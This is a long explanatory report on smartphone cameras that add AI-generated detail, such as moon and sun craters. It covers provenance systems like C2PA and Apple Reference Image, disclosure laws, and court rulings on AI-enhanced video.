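In Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?*, Sean Riley repeated the original test with the same starting image but couldn't reproduce the result. Neither could more than half a dozen of his colleagues. At best, their photos were slightly less blurry than the picture on the screen. Riley suggested that the software version, the light in the room, the amount of blur or the monitor might explain the difference, and he didn't accuse ibreakphotos of lying.

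PhoneArena had more success. Its writer tried the trick on a Galaxy S23 and got a full moon with craters, much like the one on Reddit.

These results don't contradict each other. The enhancement runs only if the phone recognises a moon, and a disc that is slightly too bright, too small or too blurry may not trigger it. A successful trial shows that the software can add craters, even if it did not do so under the conditions of a failed one. The failures do leave it unclear how often the phone adds detail. Nor do such trials show how much it adds to a photo of the real moon, which gives the software far more detail to work with.

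With Scene Optimiser off, Wong's moon turned into a white ball. This does not prove that the feature had added the craters, because it also sets the exposure, and overexposure hides craters that the lens has captured. Reports from the S23 Ultra conflict. 9to5Google's *Samsung's moon photos aren't completely fake* describes the result without Scene Optimiser as a blurry, unusable mess, while TechRadar's *Here's how I finally proved that the Galaxy S23 Ultra moon pictures* calls it a really good photo. A fair comparison would keep the exposure the same with the feature on and off. The test with two blurred moons avoided the problem because both moons were in the same photo.

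In August 2023, TechRadar's reviewer Phil Berne was watching the moon on an S23 Ultra's screen when a plane flew across it. The plane never vanished or changed colour, and the details of both the plane and the moon stayed clear. This was his main argument that the phone was not faking its moon pictures.

Berne saw this in the live view and didn't take a photo. Samsung had told Input that the final photo is usually better than the preview, because more processing happens at capture. A smooth preview is therefore weak evidence about that processing. A photo of the plane would have helped rule out a pasted moon, which would probably have covered the plane, but not a network that leaves the plane alone and adds craters around it.

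### Pasted pictures and learned detail

Critics who called the photos fake were making two different accusations. Some believed the phone pasted a stored picture of the moon over the photo. Others, including ibreakphotos, believed a model trained on pictures of the moon was adding texture to the photo. The tests had different implications for each accusation.

| Explanation | Compared with a dedicated camera's photo | Blurred moon on a monitor | Grey square on the blurred moon |
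|---|---|---|---|
| Merging and sharpening only | Craters line up | Stays without craters | Stays plain |
| A stored picture replaces the moon | Craters line up if the software aligns it | Gains craters | Disappears |
| A trained model adds detail | Craters line up | Gains craters | Gains lunar texture |
| Reported result | Craters lined up | Gained craters in some trials | Gained lunar texture |

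The evidence best fits learned detail rather than a stored texture. Weinbach found no stored texture in the S21 Ultra's camera app, and Samsung's own account describes a trained network. The grey square test can't completely rule out a stored texture, since software might blend one in at partial strength. 9to5Google, where Weinbach was writing by 2023, quotes him describing the software as an AI upscaler that "knows too much".

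Samsung's denials are therefore probably true, but incomplete. The company told PetaPixel that its software "does not apply any image overlaying", which answers the accusation about pasting but not the one about learned detail. Marques Brownlee had also said that the moon was not an overlay, and he was probably right about that, although both ibreakphotos and Daring Fireball treated him as mistaken.

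The tests also contradict Samsung's claim, reported by Creative Bloq, that the technology only sharpens real detail and does not generate new imagery, because a plain grey square has no real detail to sharpen.

Wong had distinguished between correcting a photo and adding details "from another photo taken from elsewhere". A trained network does something in between. It doesn't copy any particular photo, but the craters it draws come from its training photos rather than the owner's sensor. The detail is generated, like the textures in the Pixel's diffusion-based zoom.

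Pixel Envy's *Moon Zoom Questions* argues that the difference between enhancing and generating detail hardly matters for an object as predictable as the moon. This argument has some merit on a normal night. If the model puts each crater where it belongs, generated detail can make the photo match the moon more closely than the sensor's blurry image does. It can't reliably do the same for a face or a licence plate. The blurred-moon test shows where the detail came from, but not whether it is accurate.

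The difference matters when something about the moon is unusual, such as a passing plane, a thin cloud or a flash from a meteoroid hitting the surface. A model that fills in the usual moon could remove a small anomaly or cover it in texture, as it did the grey square. Even correct craters aren't evidence that the camera captured them. Someone who judges the lens by its moon photos will therefore overestimate how well it can photograph a distant sign. Daring Fireball similarly noted that nobody was getting 100× pictures this good of anything else.

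### Craters on the sun

The solar eclipse of August 2026 provided an unplanned known-input test. According to *Bad buzz pour Xiaomi* (Estimbre, 2026), the French site Frandroid was the first to spot and document the craters that the Xiaomi 17 Ultra added to the sun in its photos. Notebookcheck found a similar picture from the smaller Xiaomi 17 Pro.

Photographing the sun safely requires a filter, which, as Digital Camera World explains, makes it look like a dark orange orb. With the moon covering part of it, the sun also had the outline of a lunar phase. Software that looks for a bright round or crescent shape in a dark sky could easily mistake the partly covered sun for the moon.

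The solar filter and the atmosphere could not have caused the craters. Frandroid used the same filter and procedure for all four phones in its comparison, according to Creative Bloq, and only the Xiaomi's pictures had craters. The lens was not at fault either, since the craters disappeared when one owner switched off Supermoon Mode. Carlos Villasante, a Spanish owner whose picture of a cratered sun spread widely, also took what he called fantastic photos of the eclipse with the same phone on manual settings.

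Added detail is easier to detect when the software mistakes something else for the moon. If craters appear in a photo of the sun, the software must have added them. In a photo of the real moon, craters are almost certain to appear whether the lens captured them or the software drew them, so their presence is little evidence for either explanation. Such processing can go unnoticed for years because, when the software recognises the moon correctly, owners see only that their photos look good.

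Samsung said in 2021 that overlays would give similar objects the same texture if recognition went wrong. The eclipse photos also meet that standard, by which Xiaomi's phone was adding texture, though it is less clear how. Notebookcheck describes the craters as superimposed, and Villasante wrote that the phone had invented the entire surface. Distinguishing a stored picture from a trained model would require a close comparison of several of the photos. The same craters in the same places, whatever the input, would suggest a stored picture, while craters that changed with the shape and brightness of the sun would suggest a model.

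The other three phones may not render the moon any more faithfully. Frandroid's comparison shows only that they either had no such mode or did not apply it to the sun. Samsung's Galaxy S26 Ultra was among the better performers, but buyers can't tell from that where the craters in its moon photos come from.

### The makers' replies and a demand in China

Samsung ended its 2023 explanation by promising to reduce any confusion "between taking a picture of the real moon and an image of the moon". The Verge interpreted this partly as Samsung not wanting to be fooled again by inventive Reddit users. If Samsung succeeds, its phones will no longer add detail to blurred moons on monitors, which is what ibreakphotos's test detected. They could still process the real moon exactly as before, and so could Xiaomi's phones after a fix for their eclipse bug. Notebookcheck hoped for such a fix, but its report,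 published four days after the eclipse, quoted no response from Xiaomi.

In June 2019, two months after FView fired Wang for criticising Moon Mode, the site's founder, Peng Lin, published a 25-minute video making much the same accusation. According to Quartz, he said that the P30 Pro's camera could not have captured the details its software added, yet Huawei credited the results to its 50× zoom. He wanted the company to state clearly that it added detail, in its advertising and on the phone whenever someone opened Moon Mode. He also planned to leave FView and sue Huawei as an individual consumer. Huawei did not respond to Quartz's questions.

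Peng's complaint about advertising applied to more than one company. Treccani's *A noise-free moon* describes a 2023 Samsung video that showed a sharp, highly detailed moon, followed by the phrase "epic nights are coming". 9to5Google calls moon pictures the main attraction Samsung uses to show off its zoom. PetaPixel thought this marketing might be more damning than the processing, since the advertisements could lead buyers to believe the camera itself captures detail that it can't capture without AI.

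Samsung and Huawei both promoted their phones with the moon pictures, which is stronger evidence that these modes are sycophantic than the selfie cases offered. No published document shows that either company added lunar detail because people liked the results, but a photo from the same lens without that detail would have been softer and would probably have sold fewer phones.

Some writers thought the critics were overreacting. In *Samsung's Moon photos are fake*, Allison Johnson called the moon photos a small step for phone photography and "not a giant leap", and observed that people generally like the guesses their cameras make. That may be true, but people can't decide whether they like a guess if they mistake it for a measurement.

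Peng asked for a notice at the moment of capture, which the phones did not clearly provide. The Galaxy S21 Ultra displayed a yellow moon icon, and Samsung told Input that the icon meant the software had identified a night scene. When PetaPixel described Xiaomi's and Vivo's supermoon functions in 2023, they were separate modes that owners had to select. By the time of the eclipse, Xiaomi's could turn on automatically.

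## Settings, labels and signed originals as forms of disclosure

Peng Lin wanted Huawei's Moon Mode to include a notice that the phone was adding detail. Photographers would have seen it, but the people who received their photos would not have. Other forms of disclosure accompany the picture, and the iPhone 18 Pro can also keep a signed copy of what its sensor recorded. How much a manufacturer thinks it needs to disclose depends partly on what it thinks a photograph is, and executives at Samsung, Google and Apple have each defined a photograph differently.

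### What the makers think a photograph is

In early 2024, TechRadar interviewed Patrick Chomet, Samsung's head of customer experience, about the AI editing tools on the company's new phones. He brought up the moon dispute and concluded, "There is no real picture, full stop." According to PetaPixel's *Samsung Argues That There is ‘No Such Thing as a Real Picture’*, he reasoned that a sensor can only reproduce a scene, and that phones already use AI to optimise the zoom and focus. PetaPixel, which writes for photographers, objected that he was lumping all digital assistance together with all AI.

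Some pictures are better records than others, even though Chomet is right that no untouched picture exists. He relied on a standard of accuracy himself a moment later, when he said that some customers want a picture "as accurate and complete as possible" while others want to make something new. He said Samsung serves the first group by using AI to erase shadows and reflections, among other things. Someone looking through a window may ignore the reflection in the glass, so erasing it could match what they noticed, but it would also remove something that was there and that an investigator might need to work out who took the picture.

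Isaac Reynolds of Google told Wired in August 2024 that some edits help people create a picture that is "authentic to your memory", though perhaps not to a particular millisecond. Memory is a sensible standard for a keepsake but a poor test of accuracy, because people misremember colours, and recipients who weren't there have no memory to compare the picture with.

*Apple says photographs should be of things that 'really, actually happened'* (2024) quotes the company's vice president of camera software engineering describing a photograph as a celebration of something real. According to 9to5Mac, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, spoke that year of conveying accurate information rather than fantasy.

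The companies' products differ less than these statements do. When Apple (2026) announced the iPhone 18 Pro, it also promoted tools that extend a photo or change its composition afterwards, and an image generator that now produces photorealistic pictures. The same announcement introduced the signed copy, Apple Reference Image. Apple now offers one picture to enjoy and another to check it against, which comes close to serving both of Chomet's two kinds of customer.

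### Switches, support pages and visible marks

A setting informs only the person who finds it. Samsung's customers can turn off Scene Optimiser, and Google's camera app indicates when face retouching is on, but someone who receives a photo can't tell from it whether the owner had these features on.

Anyone can read a support page, and it has room for an explanation, as Samsung's page on moon photographs showed. But it describes what the software does in general, so readers can't use it to determine whether the craters in a particular picture were captured by the lens or added by the software.

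Since the Galaxy S24, Samsung's phones have put a small visible mark in the corner of pictures that owners change with the generative editing tool. Recipients can see the mark without special software, but it doesn't show what changed, and anyone can crop it off. Samsung also designed the mark for edits that owners request, whereas the moon dispute was about processing that runs without a request.

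Invisible watermarks are harder to remove. Google's SynthID slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that detection software can recognise, often after cropping or compression. Apple plans to add SynthID to most edited images in a software update before the end of 2026, depending on the edits. Viewers need access to a detector to check for the watermark, and a positive result doesn't show whether AI removed a lamp post or changed a face.

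### Names for different kinds of picture

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry, maintains a list of "digital source types" that software can write into a file. C2PA, the coalition behind Content Credentials, uses this field as the main signal of whether a model generated a picture, AI enhanced it, a device captured it or a person edited it. Five of the terms cover most phone pictures:

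| IPTC term, in short | What it means | A picture that would fit |
|---|---|---|
| Digital capture | A camera recorded a real scene | A single exposure from a dedicated camera |
| Multi-frame computational capture | Software merged several frames, using signal processing or AI that isn't generative | An ordinary HDR+ photo |
| Human-edited media | A person corrected or enhanced the picture without generative tools | A snapshot cropped and brightened by hand |
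| Edited using generative AI | A generative model changed or added part of the picture | A Pixel photo at 100× zoom |
| Created using generative AI | A model produced the whole picture | A picture made from a written request |

The category for multi-frame capture is valuable because it lets manufacturers label merging as a normal way to take a photograph. Without it, they would have to label a merged burst either inaccurately as a single exposure or as an edit, which would make almost every phone picture look suspicious.

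The difficult cases lie between the second and fourth rows. Samsung's moon network starts from a merged burst and adds texture it learned from other pictures. The photo belongs in the fourth row if Samsung regards the network as generative, but it could go in the second, beside a picture with no learned craters, if Samsung regards the network as a detail enhancer. YouTube's argument about "traditional machine learning" also depended on the meaning of "generative". When labels are based on the type of software, whoever classifies the software decides which label applies. Viewers would learn more from a field that recorded whether the model could add things the sensor hadn't captured.

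None of these terms describes aesthetic choices either. Two HDR+ photos could have the same source type even if one had natural colours and the other had the bright, saturated look that wins blind votes.

C2PA has since added more precise fields, which can record the regions of an image that AI affected, the model used, how much a person supervised the work, and the prompts and reference images that went into it. Marking regions would be very useful when a lamp post has been erased. It would help less with a zoom picture, where the model may have rebuilt everything except the people and the viewer wants to know which of the rebuilt letters are right.

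### What a Content Credential signs

Anyone can type a false source type into a file. C2PA Content Credentials make this kind of tampering detectable with a digital signature.

The software first gathers its statements about the picture, such as the device, the time, the source type and any edits. It then runs the image data through a hash function $H$, which reduces a file of any size to a short fingerprint. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different fingerprint. The software puts this fingerprint and the statements into one record, $m$, and signs it with a secret key $k$:

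$$s=\mathrm{Sign}_{k}\big(H(m)\big)$$

The file contains $m$, $s$ and a certificate with the matching public key. A viewer's software recalculates the fingerprints and uses the public key to check $s$. If someone has changed the picture or the statements since signing, the check fails. The software also checks whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers, since a forger could otherwise make a new key and sign whatever they liked.

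A valid result shows that a known signer made these statements about this exact file and that nobody has altered either since, but the statements may still be false. In *C2PA Investigations* (2025), the software developer Tim Bray gives the harmless example of a photograph from a Leica camera that signs its pictures. The credential correctly identified the camera but gave the wrong date, because the photographer hadn't set the camera's clock.

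According to Google's *10 things to know about the camera on Pixel 10*, the phones released in August 2025 were the first with Content Credentials built into their own camera app. The app attaches them to every photo it creates, including ordinary ones, entirely on the phone. In a post that September, Google's security team explained that if only AI pictures have labels, people may assume that every picture without a label is real. Google therefore preferred to separate pictures that come with proof of how they were made from pictures that don't.

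The phone creates the credential after merging, tone mapping and sharpening, so its fingerprint matches the finished photo and not the sensor data. Google says the result documents the image's "full journey", which overstates its detail. A credential can record that the phone merged several frames or used AI, but not how much the phone brightened a face or smoothed the skin.

### What survives sharing

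Credentials survive if people pass on the exact file. Editing programs that support the standard can also preserve the file's history by adding a new signed record that refers to the old one. This matters to newspapers because, as Starling Lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* explains, routine crops, exposure corrections and captions change a file's fingerprint without changing the facts it shows.

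Many other programs break the chain of records. A social network may compress an uploaded photo again and discard its metadata, and a screenshot creates a new file with none of the old records. C2PA's guidance for developers says stripping metadata is common in the industry and names The New York Times among the publishers that did it. It recommends against removing credentials completely. To save space, a publisher can store them elsewhere and leave a link in the file. A watermark or a fingerprint based on the picture's appearance can also help software find a lost record, although these matches are less certain than exact ones.

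Viewers can therefore infer very little from a missing credential. The photographer may have used an older phone, a website may have removed the data, or somebody may have faked the picture. Even viewers who look for credentials will seldom find them. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) describes a browser extension that displays them as "mostly useless" after a two-week test. It blames the uneven rollout, which began with Leica and Nikon in 2022 and reached other camera makers years later.

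### How Apple Reference Image works

Apple published the design of its alternative to C2PA-based systems on 15 September 2026. The company objects that those systems attach information after capture, so malicious software on the phone could replace the picture before it is signed. Someone could also feed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the processor. Signing the raw sensor values would prevent this, but people can't view raw values, and whoever converts them into a picture could alter it.

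In Apple's approach, the sensor signs the raw data. A server that outside experts can inspect then turns the data into a picture, which Apple also signs.

Sam Gregory (2026) writes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each sensor generates its own key when it is first switched on at the factory, and never releases the secret half. Apple certifies only the public half. Gregory helped develop C2PA's guiding principles and its assessment of possible harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch.

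When an owner chooses Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a state that prevents its own software from modifying the pixels. The sensor signs the pixels immediately after capture, before they reach the phone's operating system. A separate security chip, the Secure Enclave, signs the few details that originate outside the sensor, such as the digital zoom setting. These details can't alter the pixel values. Apple calls the resulting file a "secure digital negative".

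The negative also contains evidence of when the sensor captured it. Phone clocks are easy to change, so Apple relies on time tokens from its own servers. The phone requests a new token every 15 minutes on average and keeps the latest, which the sensor signs together with the pixels. Since nobody could have known the token before Apple issued it, the photo must be more recent than the token. After capture, the phone requests another token for the finished bundle, which proves that the photo already existed by then.

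If $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the two times, Apple guarantees that

$$t_1\le t_{\text{capture}}\le t_2$$

With good reception, the gap might be a few minutes. According to TechSpot's *Apple details how the iPhone 18 Pro can cryptographically prove a photo* (2026), a phone without a connection can add the upper limit later. A hiker without reception from 10 a.m. to 4 p.m. could prove only that a photo comes from those six hours. This range is less precise than an ordinary timestamp, but setting the phone's clock wrong can't change it.

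The phone uploads the negative only if the owner decides to develop it. The upload goes to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing data on servers that Apple is not supposed to be able to see into. The servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and security chip belong to the same iPhone, and check that approved software is doing the work. They then fill in the colour mosaic, map the tones and compress the picture into a JPEG. Apple says experts can examine this software to verify that it doesn't alter the negative.

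Finally, Apple's signing service signs the JPEG. The signature combines RSA, a widely used method, with a newer method designed to withstand quantum computers, so the picture should remain verifiable for decades. All reference images carry the same Apple signature, with no public credential for the photographer or phone.

The owner gets an ordinary photo they can edit freely and a reference image that nobody can edit without invalidating its signature. Apple's Photos app displays them together. If the owner has erased a bystander from the ordinary photo, the bystander still appears in the reference image. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes that other apps can display reference images too.

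### Withdrawing a signed picture

Apple assumes that somebody will eventually defeat the system, so it can revoke a single picture or every picture from one sensor. Its servers give each reference image a confidence score based on whether the raw data have the physical characteristics of an Apple sensor. If the pictures from one camera drift too far from what its sensor should produce, Apple can revoke them all. According to Gregory, an AI model assigns the scores and Apple keeps its workings secret, which he finds defensible because publishing them would help forgers.

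The design has to verify pictures without exposing photographers. Apple keeps a private record that links picture identifiers to sensors but contains no images. Phones check pictures against a list stored on the device, so Apple doesn't learn which picture the viewer is looking at. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Apple's Verified Photography System* that the system can also verify that several pictures came from the same iPhone, but one of his readers pointed out that, according to Apple's paper, outside observers can't tell this.

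Another reader asked what would stop someone from breaking into a journalist's phone to get all of its pictures revoked. Apple can reduce this risk by revoking pictures one at a time, but viewers must trust it to decide which are fraudulent. Anonymity also requires trust in Apple, and InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports developers' objections that it depends on Apple's cloud.

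The owner can also compromise the anonymity by accident. According to Apple's support advice, quoted by a commenter on Schneier's post, a negative shared before development may reveal the phone's serial number and contain the full frame, regardless of zoom. Someone who zoomed in to keep a companion out of the picture could still share the companion's face.

### Where the reference image falls short

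Owners have to turn the feature on, and it works only with the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. At launch, it was unavailable in China because of regulatory requirements, and phones in the European Union could develop and display reference images but not capture them.

Reference Image covers only one camera, so an iPhone owner can't use it to check selfies, which come from the front camera, or long-zoom shots, which normally use a telephoto lens. Those kinds of picture caused most of the disputes over processing.

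A valid reference image can also mislead, because it can't show whether someone staged the scene, and the sensor will sign a photograph of a screen. An iPhone pointed at the monitor in ibreakphotos's test would produce a genuine reference image of what looked like a moon. Apps that verify photographs have long checked for photographs of screens, but Gregory notes that Apple's paper doesn't specify whether its fraud analysis does.

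The signature also doesn't make the rendering neutral. Rendering on Apple's servers still requires an assumed colour for the light and a choice of tone curve, and PetaPixel's *Apple’s RAW Processing is Finally Evolving After a Decade* (2026) describes such decisions in Apple's ordinary raw software as partly artistic. Experts who inspect the server code can confirm that it applies the published curve and adds no craters, but they can't confirm that the curve is the right one. If Apple's engineers preferred slightly lighter faces, every reference image would show lighter faces and still carry a valid signature.

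A reference image might match the scene less closely than the ordinary photo in some respects. The steps Apple lists do not include merging a burst. If the reference comes from one exposure, it will be noisier, but a viewer can rely on the noise being real.

Even so, the mode lets phone owners see for the first time roughly what their phone's usual processing does to a scene. They can compare the two pictures, as Shull could compare his two copies of the same video. The comparison is rough because Apple developed both pictures, but it would show an added crater or a missing scar.

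### The case for C2PA

C2PA does not seem to have published a direct reply to Apple, but its documents and Google's design answer parts of the criticism. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what each system is for.

Apple says that tying pictures to a public identity can endanger photographers. The C2PA standard behind Content Credentials doesn't require a photographer's name. Google's security team wrote that the Pixel 10 uses a new key and certificate for each picture so that nobody can link two pictures through their credentials. Apple's objection therefore applies to some products that use the standard rather than to the standard itself.

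Its complaint about security is stronger. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6III would attach a valid credential to a picture it hadn't taken if he loaded the file onto the camera and used the multiple-exposure function. A sensor that signs its own pixels would have blocked the trick. Nikon suspended its service and revoked the certificates it had issued. This shows that a C2PA system can recover from a failure, but honest photographers lost their certificates too.

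On the other hand, C2PA can describe much more, including video, sound, documents, and edits by many people using products from different companies. Reference Image shows the picture before editing and lets the viewer judge the difference, without trying to justify the edit. C2PA (2025) calls its own standard "not a cure-all" and recommends using it alongside fact-checking and forensic analysis. One of Schneier's readers suggested that Apple could have done everything within C2PA, which would have made the results easier for other companies' software to read.

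Gregory, who has worked on both sides of this question, praises Apple for the strength of its evidence and for separating trust in an image from the photographer's identity. For ordinary phone pictures, though, having a credential at all may matter more than how strong it is. A Pixel owner who happens to photograph a car accident already has a credential, while an iPhone owner has one only if they switched to Reference mode before the crash.

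### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act makes some disclosure compulsory. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form, so software can detect that AI generated or manipulated it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a later amendment postponed this duty to 2 December 2026. A separate duty to clearly label deepfakes has applied since 2 August, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. This duty falls on whoever uses the AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes, so it wouldn't normally apply to someone posting holiday pictures.

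For phone cameras, the important part of Article 50(2) is an exemption. The marking duty does not apply where AI performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it doesn't substantially alter the input or its meaning. Noise reduction and tone mapping almost certainly qualify. The harder cases depend on what "substantially" means:

- Skin smoothing changes many pixels and leaves the picture's meaning alone, unless the person had a bruise.
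- Added craters on a photograph of the real moon change the texture, but the picture still shows the moon. A manufacturer could argue that the exemption applies.
- Craters on the sun change what the picture appears to show. So does a wrong letter on a licence plate.

The same zoom software could therefore fall within the exemption for one photo and outside it for the next, and the phone cannot determine which. A manufacturer that relied on the exemption would be assuming that its model makes no meaningful mistakes. The Pixel avoids this problem by marking every picture that its model processes.

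A code of practice explains how companies can comply. Independent experts prepared it with help from the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page describes it as voluntary. The law firm Reed Smith reports that the final version came out on 10 June 2026 and has since been formally found adequate. The code combines signed metadata with watermarks, so that one can survive if the other doesn't. Freshfields, another law firm, adds that companies following the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Otherwise, someone checking a picture would have to run each company's detector.

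California's laws come closer to regulating cameras. SB 942, the AI Transparency Act of 2024, requires large providers of generative AI to offer a free detection tool, embed hidden disclosures in the content their systems create, and let users add visible ones. AB 853, passed in 2025, postponed those duties to 2 August 2026 and added others. From January 2027, large online platforms must show users when provenance data are available, and must not knowingly strip data that follow a recognised standard. If platforms comply, this could fix the greatest weakness in C2PA.

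AB 853 also covers cameras, phones and voice recorders that manufacturers first produce for sale in California from 1 January 2028. As far as is technically feasible under widely adopted standards, these devices must let users include a hidden disclosure in the content they capture, and this option must be on by default. The disclosure must name the manufacturer and the device, and give the time and date when the device created or altered the content.

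Those details establish where a picture came from, but not whether the device smoothed a face or sharpened a number plate with a generative model, although SB 942's separate rules might apply to the model. A phone could add detail that wasn't in the scene and still meet the requirement for capture devices, as long as it gave its own name and the right time.

### Whether viewers understand the labels

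These disclosures help only if people notice them and interpret them correctly. C2PA's guidance on how apps should present credentials recommends layers of detail. A viewer first sees a small icon, can open a short summary, and can then go on to the full record. This keeps the screen uncluttered but hides the useful information from anyone who doesn't tap the icon.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng and colleagues (2023) showed 595 people in the United States and Britain social media posts with and without provenance details. As the designers of such systems hope, the details often made participants doubt deceptive pictures, especially when they revealed that someone had combined several images. But when the provenance data were incomplete or invalid, some participants also stopped believing honest pictures. They confused whether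 the record was in order with whether the picture was truthful.

People could easily take a genuine phone photograph for a fake, since websites often damage the record attached to it. They seem just as likely to make the opposite mistake and read a valid signature as a guarantee that the camera showed things as they were. Poynter compares Content Credentials to a nutrition label, which lists what is in the food without promising that it is good for you. The comparison is helpful, but shoppers already know that food has ingredients, while many phone owners have never heard that their phones process the pictures they take.

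The wording of a label also affects how people interpret it. In *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* (2023), Epstein and colleagues asked people in five countries which content various terms should apply to. People associated "AI generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and words such as "manipulated" with an intention to mislead. No single label conveyed both how a picture was made and whether people should believe it.

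In 2024 Meta used metadata to label pictures on Facebook and Instagram "Made with AI". Photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. In July Meta changed it to "AI info", and in September it moved the label into a menu for pictures that had been edited with AI but not generated by it. The new wording was less misleading about retouched photographs, but it gave viewers less information, and after September many of them would no longer see the label on edited pictures.

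These studies tested labels beside social media pictures that someone else had made, so they don't show how owners respond to disclosures about their own phones. The Pixel users who proudly posted AI-enhanced pictures of the lunar eclipse had either not noticed or not understood Google's disclosures, which is a discouraging hint.

### Exposures and the fear of deepfakes

Some of these disclosures clearly came after the companies' practices had been exposed, including Samsung's English-language explanation of its moon photographs and YouTube's opt-out. Google's decision on face retouching came from its own research on wellbeing, not in response to a scandal.

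Signed pictures have a different history. Gregory and his colleagues at WITNESS, a human rights organisation, began building tools for verifiable photos and videos about fifteen years ago, because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. They raised the idea with Apple around 2016 or 2017. Gregory says they were too early and that generative AI later made the problem far more urgent.

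That urgency shows in how companies justify the technology. Adobe's *Authenticity in the age of AI* (2024) promoted Content Credentials with warnings about viral deepfakes and the upcoming US election. Apple's paper on Reference Image likewise opens by discussing AI tools that generate or alter photorealistic images. Neither mentions smoothed selfies or moon photos as a reason.

Public exposure of phone processing led mostly to settings and help pages, which reach the phone's owner. Signatures and laws, which reach everyone else, came from the fear of deepfakes. This helps explain why signed records identify AI edits much better than they describe a camera's defaults. Their designers were worried about people who lie with pictures, not about phones that lighten every face by the same amount.

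## Processed images in courts, newsrooms and offices

In November 2021, lawyers in a Wisconsin murder trial argued about whether zooming in on a video with an iPad would show the jury more of what happened or something the software had made up. Both sides accepted that the original recording was genuine.

### Pinch-to-zoom in the Rittenhouse trial

Kyle Rittenhouse shot three people, two of them fatally, during protests in Kenosha in August 2020, and said he had acted in self-defence. At his trial, prosecutors wanted to play footage of the first killing on an iPad and pinch to zoom in. Mark Richards, a defence lawyer, objected that Apple's software was "creating what it thinks is there, not what necessarily is there", according to TechSpot's *Kyle Rittenhouse defense claims Apple AI manipulates footage*. Thomas Binger, the lead prosecutor, replied that almost everyone understands pinch-to-zoom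 and that it doesn't alter an image in that way.

Judge Bruce Schroeder rejected a comparison between zooming and using a magnifying glass, and he told the prosecution to prove that zooming was harmless. Woodward (2021) noted that Richards had said he knew nothing about the technology "at all". The judge wanted an expert but would not adjourn the trial while prosecutors looked for one, so they showed the footage without zooming.

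Both lawyers were partly right. Enlarging a picture four times in each direction produces 16 pixels for every original one, and software has to calculate the new values. In the simplest smooth method, a new pixel between neighbours with values $a$ and $b$ gets

$$v=(1-t)\,a+t\,b,\qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

where $t$ is its position between them. The result always lies between $a$ and $b$, so this method can blur an edge but can't draw a gun. Richards was right that zooming adds pixels. His claim that the software guesses at the scene would be true of a generative model, but ordinary enlargement involves no such guess, and he gave no reason to think the iPad did anything else.

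The next day the same issue arose over a still that the state crime laboratory had enlarged with different software. Schroeder admitted the still as evidence. CTV News' *Blow up at Rittenhouse trial over enlarging photos and video* reports that he let the defence question the analyst about the software in front of the jury, who could then decide how much weight to give the image. NBC Chicago's *Rittenhouse Trial Judge Allows Jury to Weigh “Pinch-to-Zoom” Enlarged Image Evidence* quotes his warning to prosecutors that a conviction would "fall like a house of cards" if the method later proved unreliable.

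In a less famous dispute at the trial, the defence asked for a mistrial because it had received a smaller file of one video than the version the jury saw. Prosecutors called this a "technological glitch", according to WHYY's *Rittenhouse jury to resume after fresh mistrial request*. The loss of detail was more certain here than in the dispute over zooming in on an iPad, because shrinking a video file usually discards detail and zooming in does not change the file. The jury acquitted Rittenhouse, so nobody had to decide whether either problem would have undone a conviction.

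### The enhanced video in Washington v. Puloka

In the second case, the defence wanted to use processed video. Washington State had charged Joshua Puloka with three murders after a 2021 shooting at a sports bar in the city of Des Moines. A bystander's iPhone video of about ten seconds of the shooting was already in evidence. The defence also offered a version that its expert had processed with Topaz Video AI and Adobe Premiere Pro. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, the expert said that the original had low resolution, motion blur and "blocky" edges, and that the processing had added clarity.

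The expert's background was in creative video production. The state called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst, who testified that the program had added about 16 times as many pixels as the original had, using a method that forensic video experts had not reviewed. KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video in Des Moines sports bar* reports that he considered the result a fake video that nobody could analyse forensically.

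The number of pixels is the weaker part of that testimony, because a plain fourfold enlargement increases it about as much. The source of the new pixel values matters more. Topaz's program gets them partly from patterns it learned from other footage, so its sharpened detail can look right even when it is wrong. Topaz Labs said it strongly recommends against using its AI technology for forensic or legal purposes.

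Judge Leroy McCullough excluded the enhanced video on 29 March 2024, and both sides used the original. He gave several reasons:

- Washington's courts apply the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant experts generally accept a new technique. Forensic video analysts had not accepted this one.
- The program's methods were opaque. The law firm Quinn Emanuel summarises his finding that the video represented what the model "thinks" the picture should show instead of what happened.
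- The enhanced version would hold the jury's attention, and the risk of unfair prejudice outweighed its value as evidence.
- It could confuse the eyewitness testimony and lead to what he called, in a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2024), a "time-consuming trial within a trial" about the software.

If the defence had wanted only to show jurors where to look, it could have slowed the original video down or circled part of it. A sharper picture is more persuasive than a blurry one even if it contains no more information about what happened, and jurors who had seen the sharp version might have found it hard to go back to the blurry one.

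Neither ruling binds other courts, and the original in Puloka was itself a phone video, so it had already undergone noise reduction and compression. The court excluded a copy that someone had processed after recording, which the other side could compare with the original. When a phone does similar processing before saving the file, there may be no earlier version to compare it with.

### Draft rules for evidence

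American federal courts have no specific rule for either situation. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a panel of judges and lawyers that proposes changes, has put its two drafts on hold.

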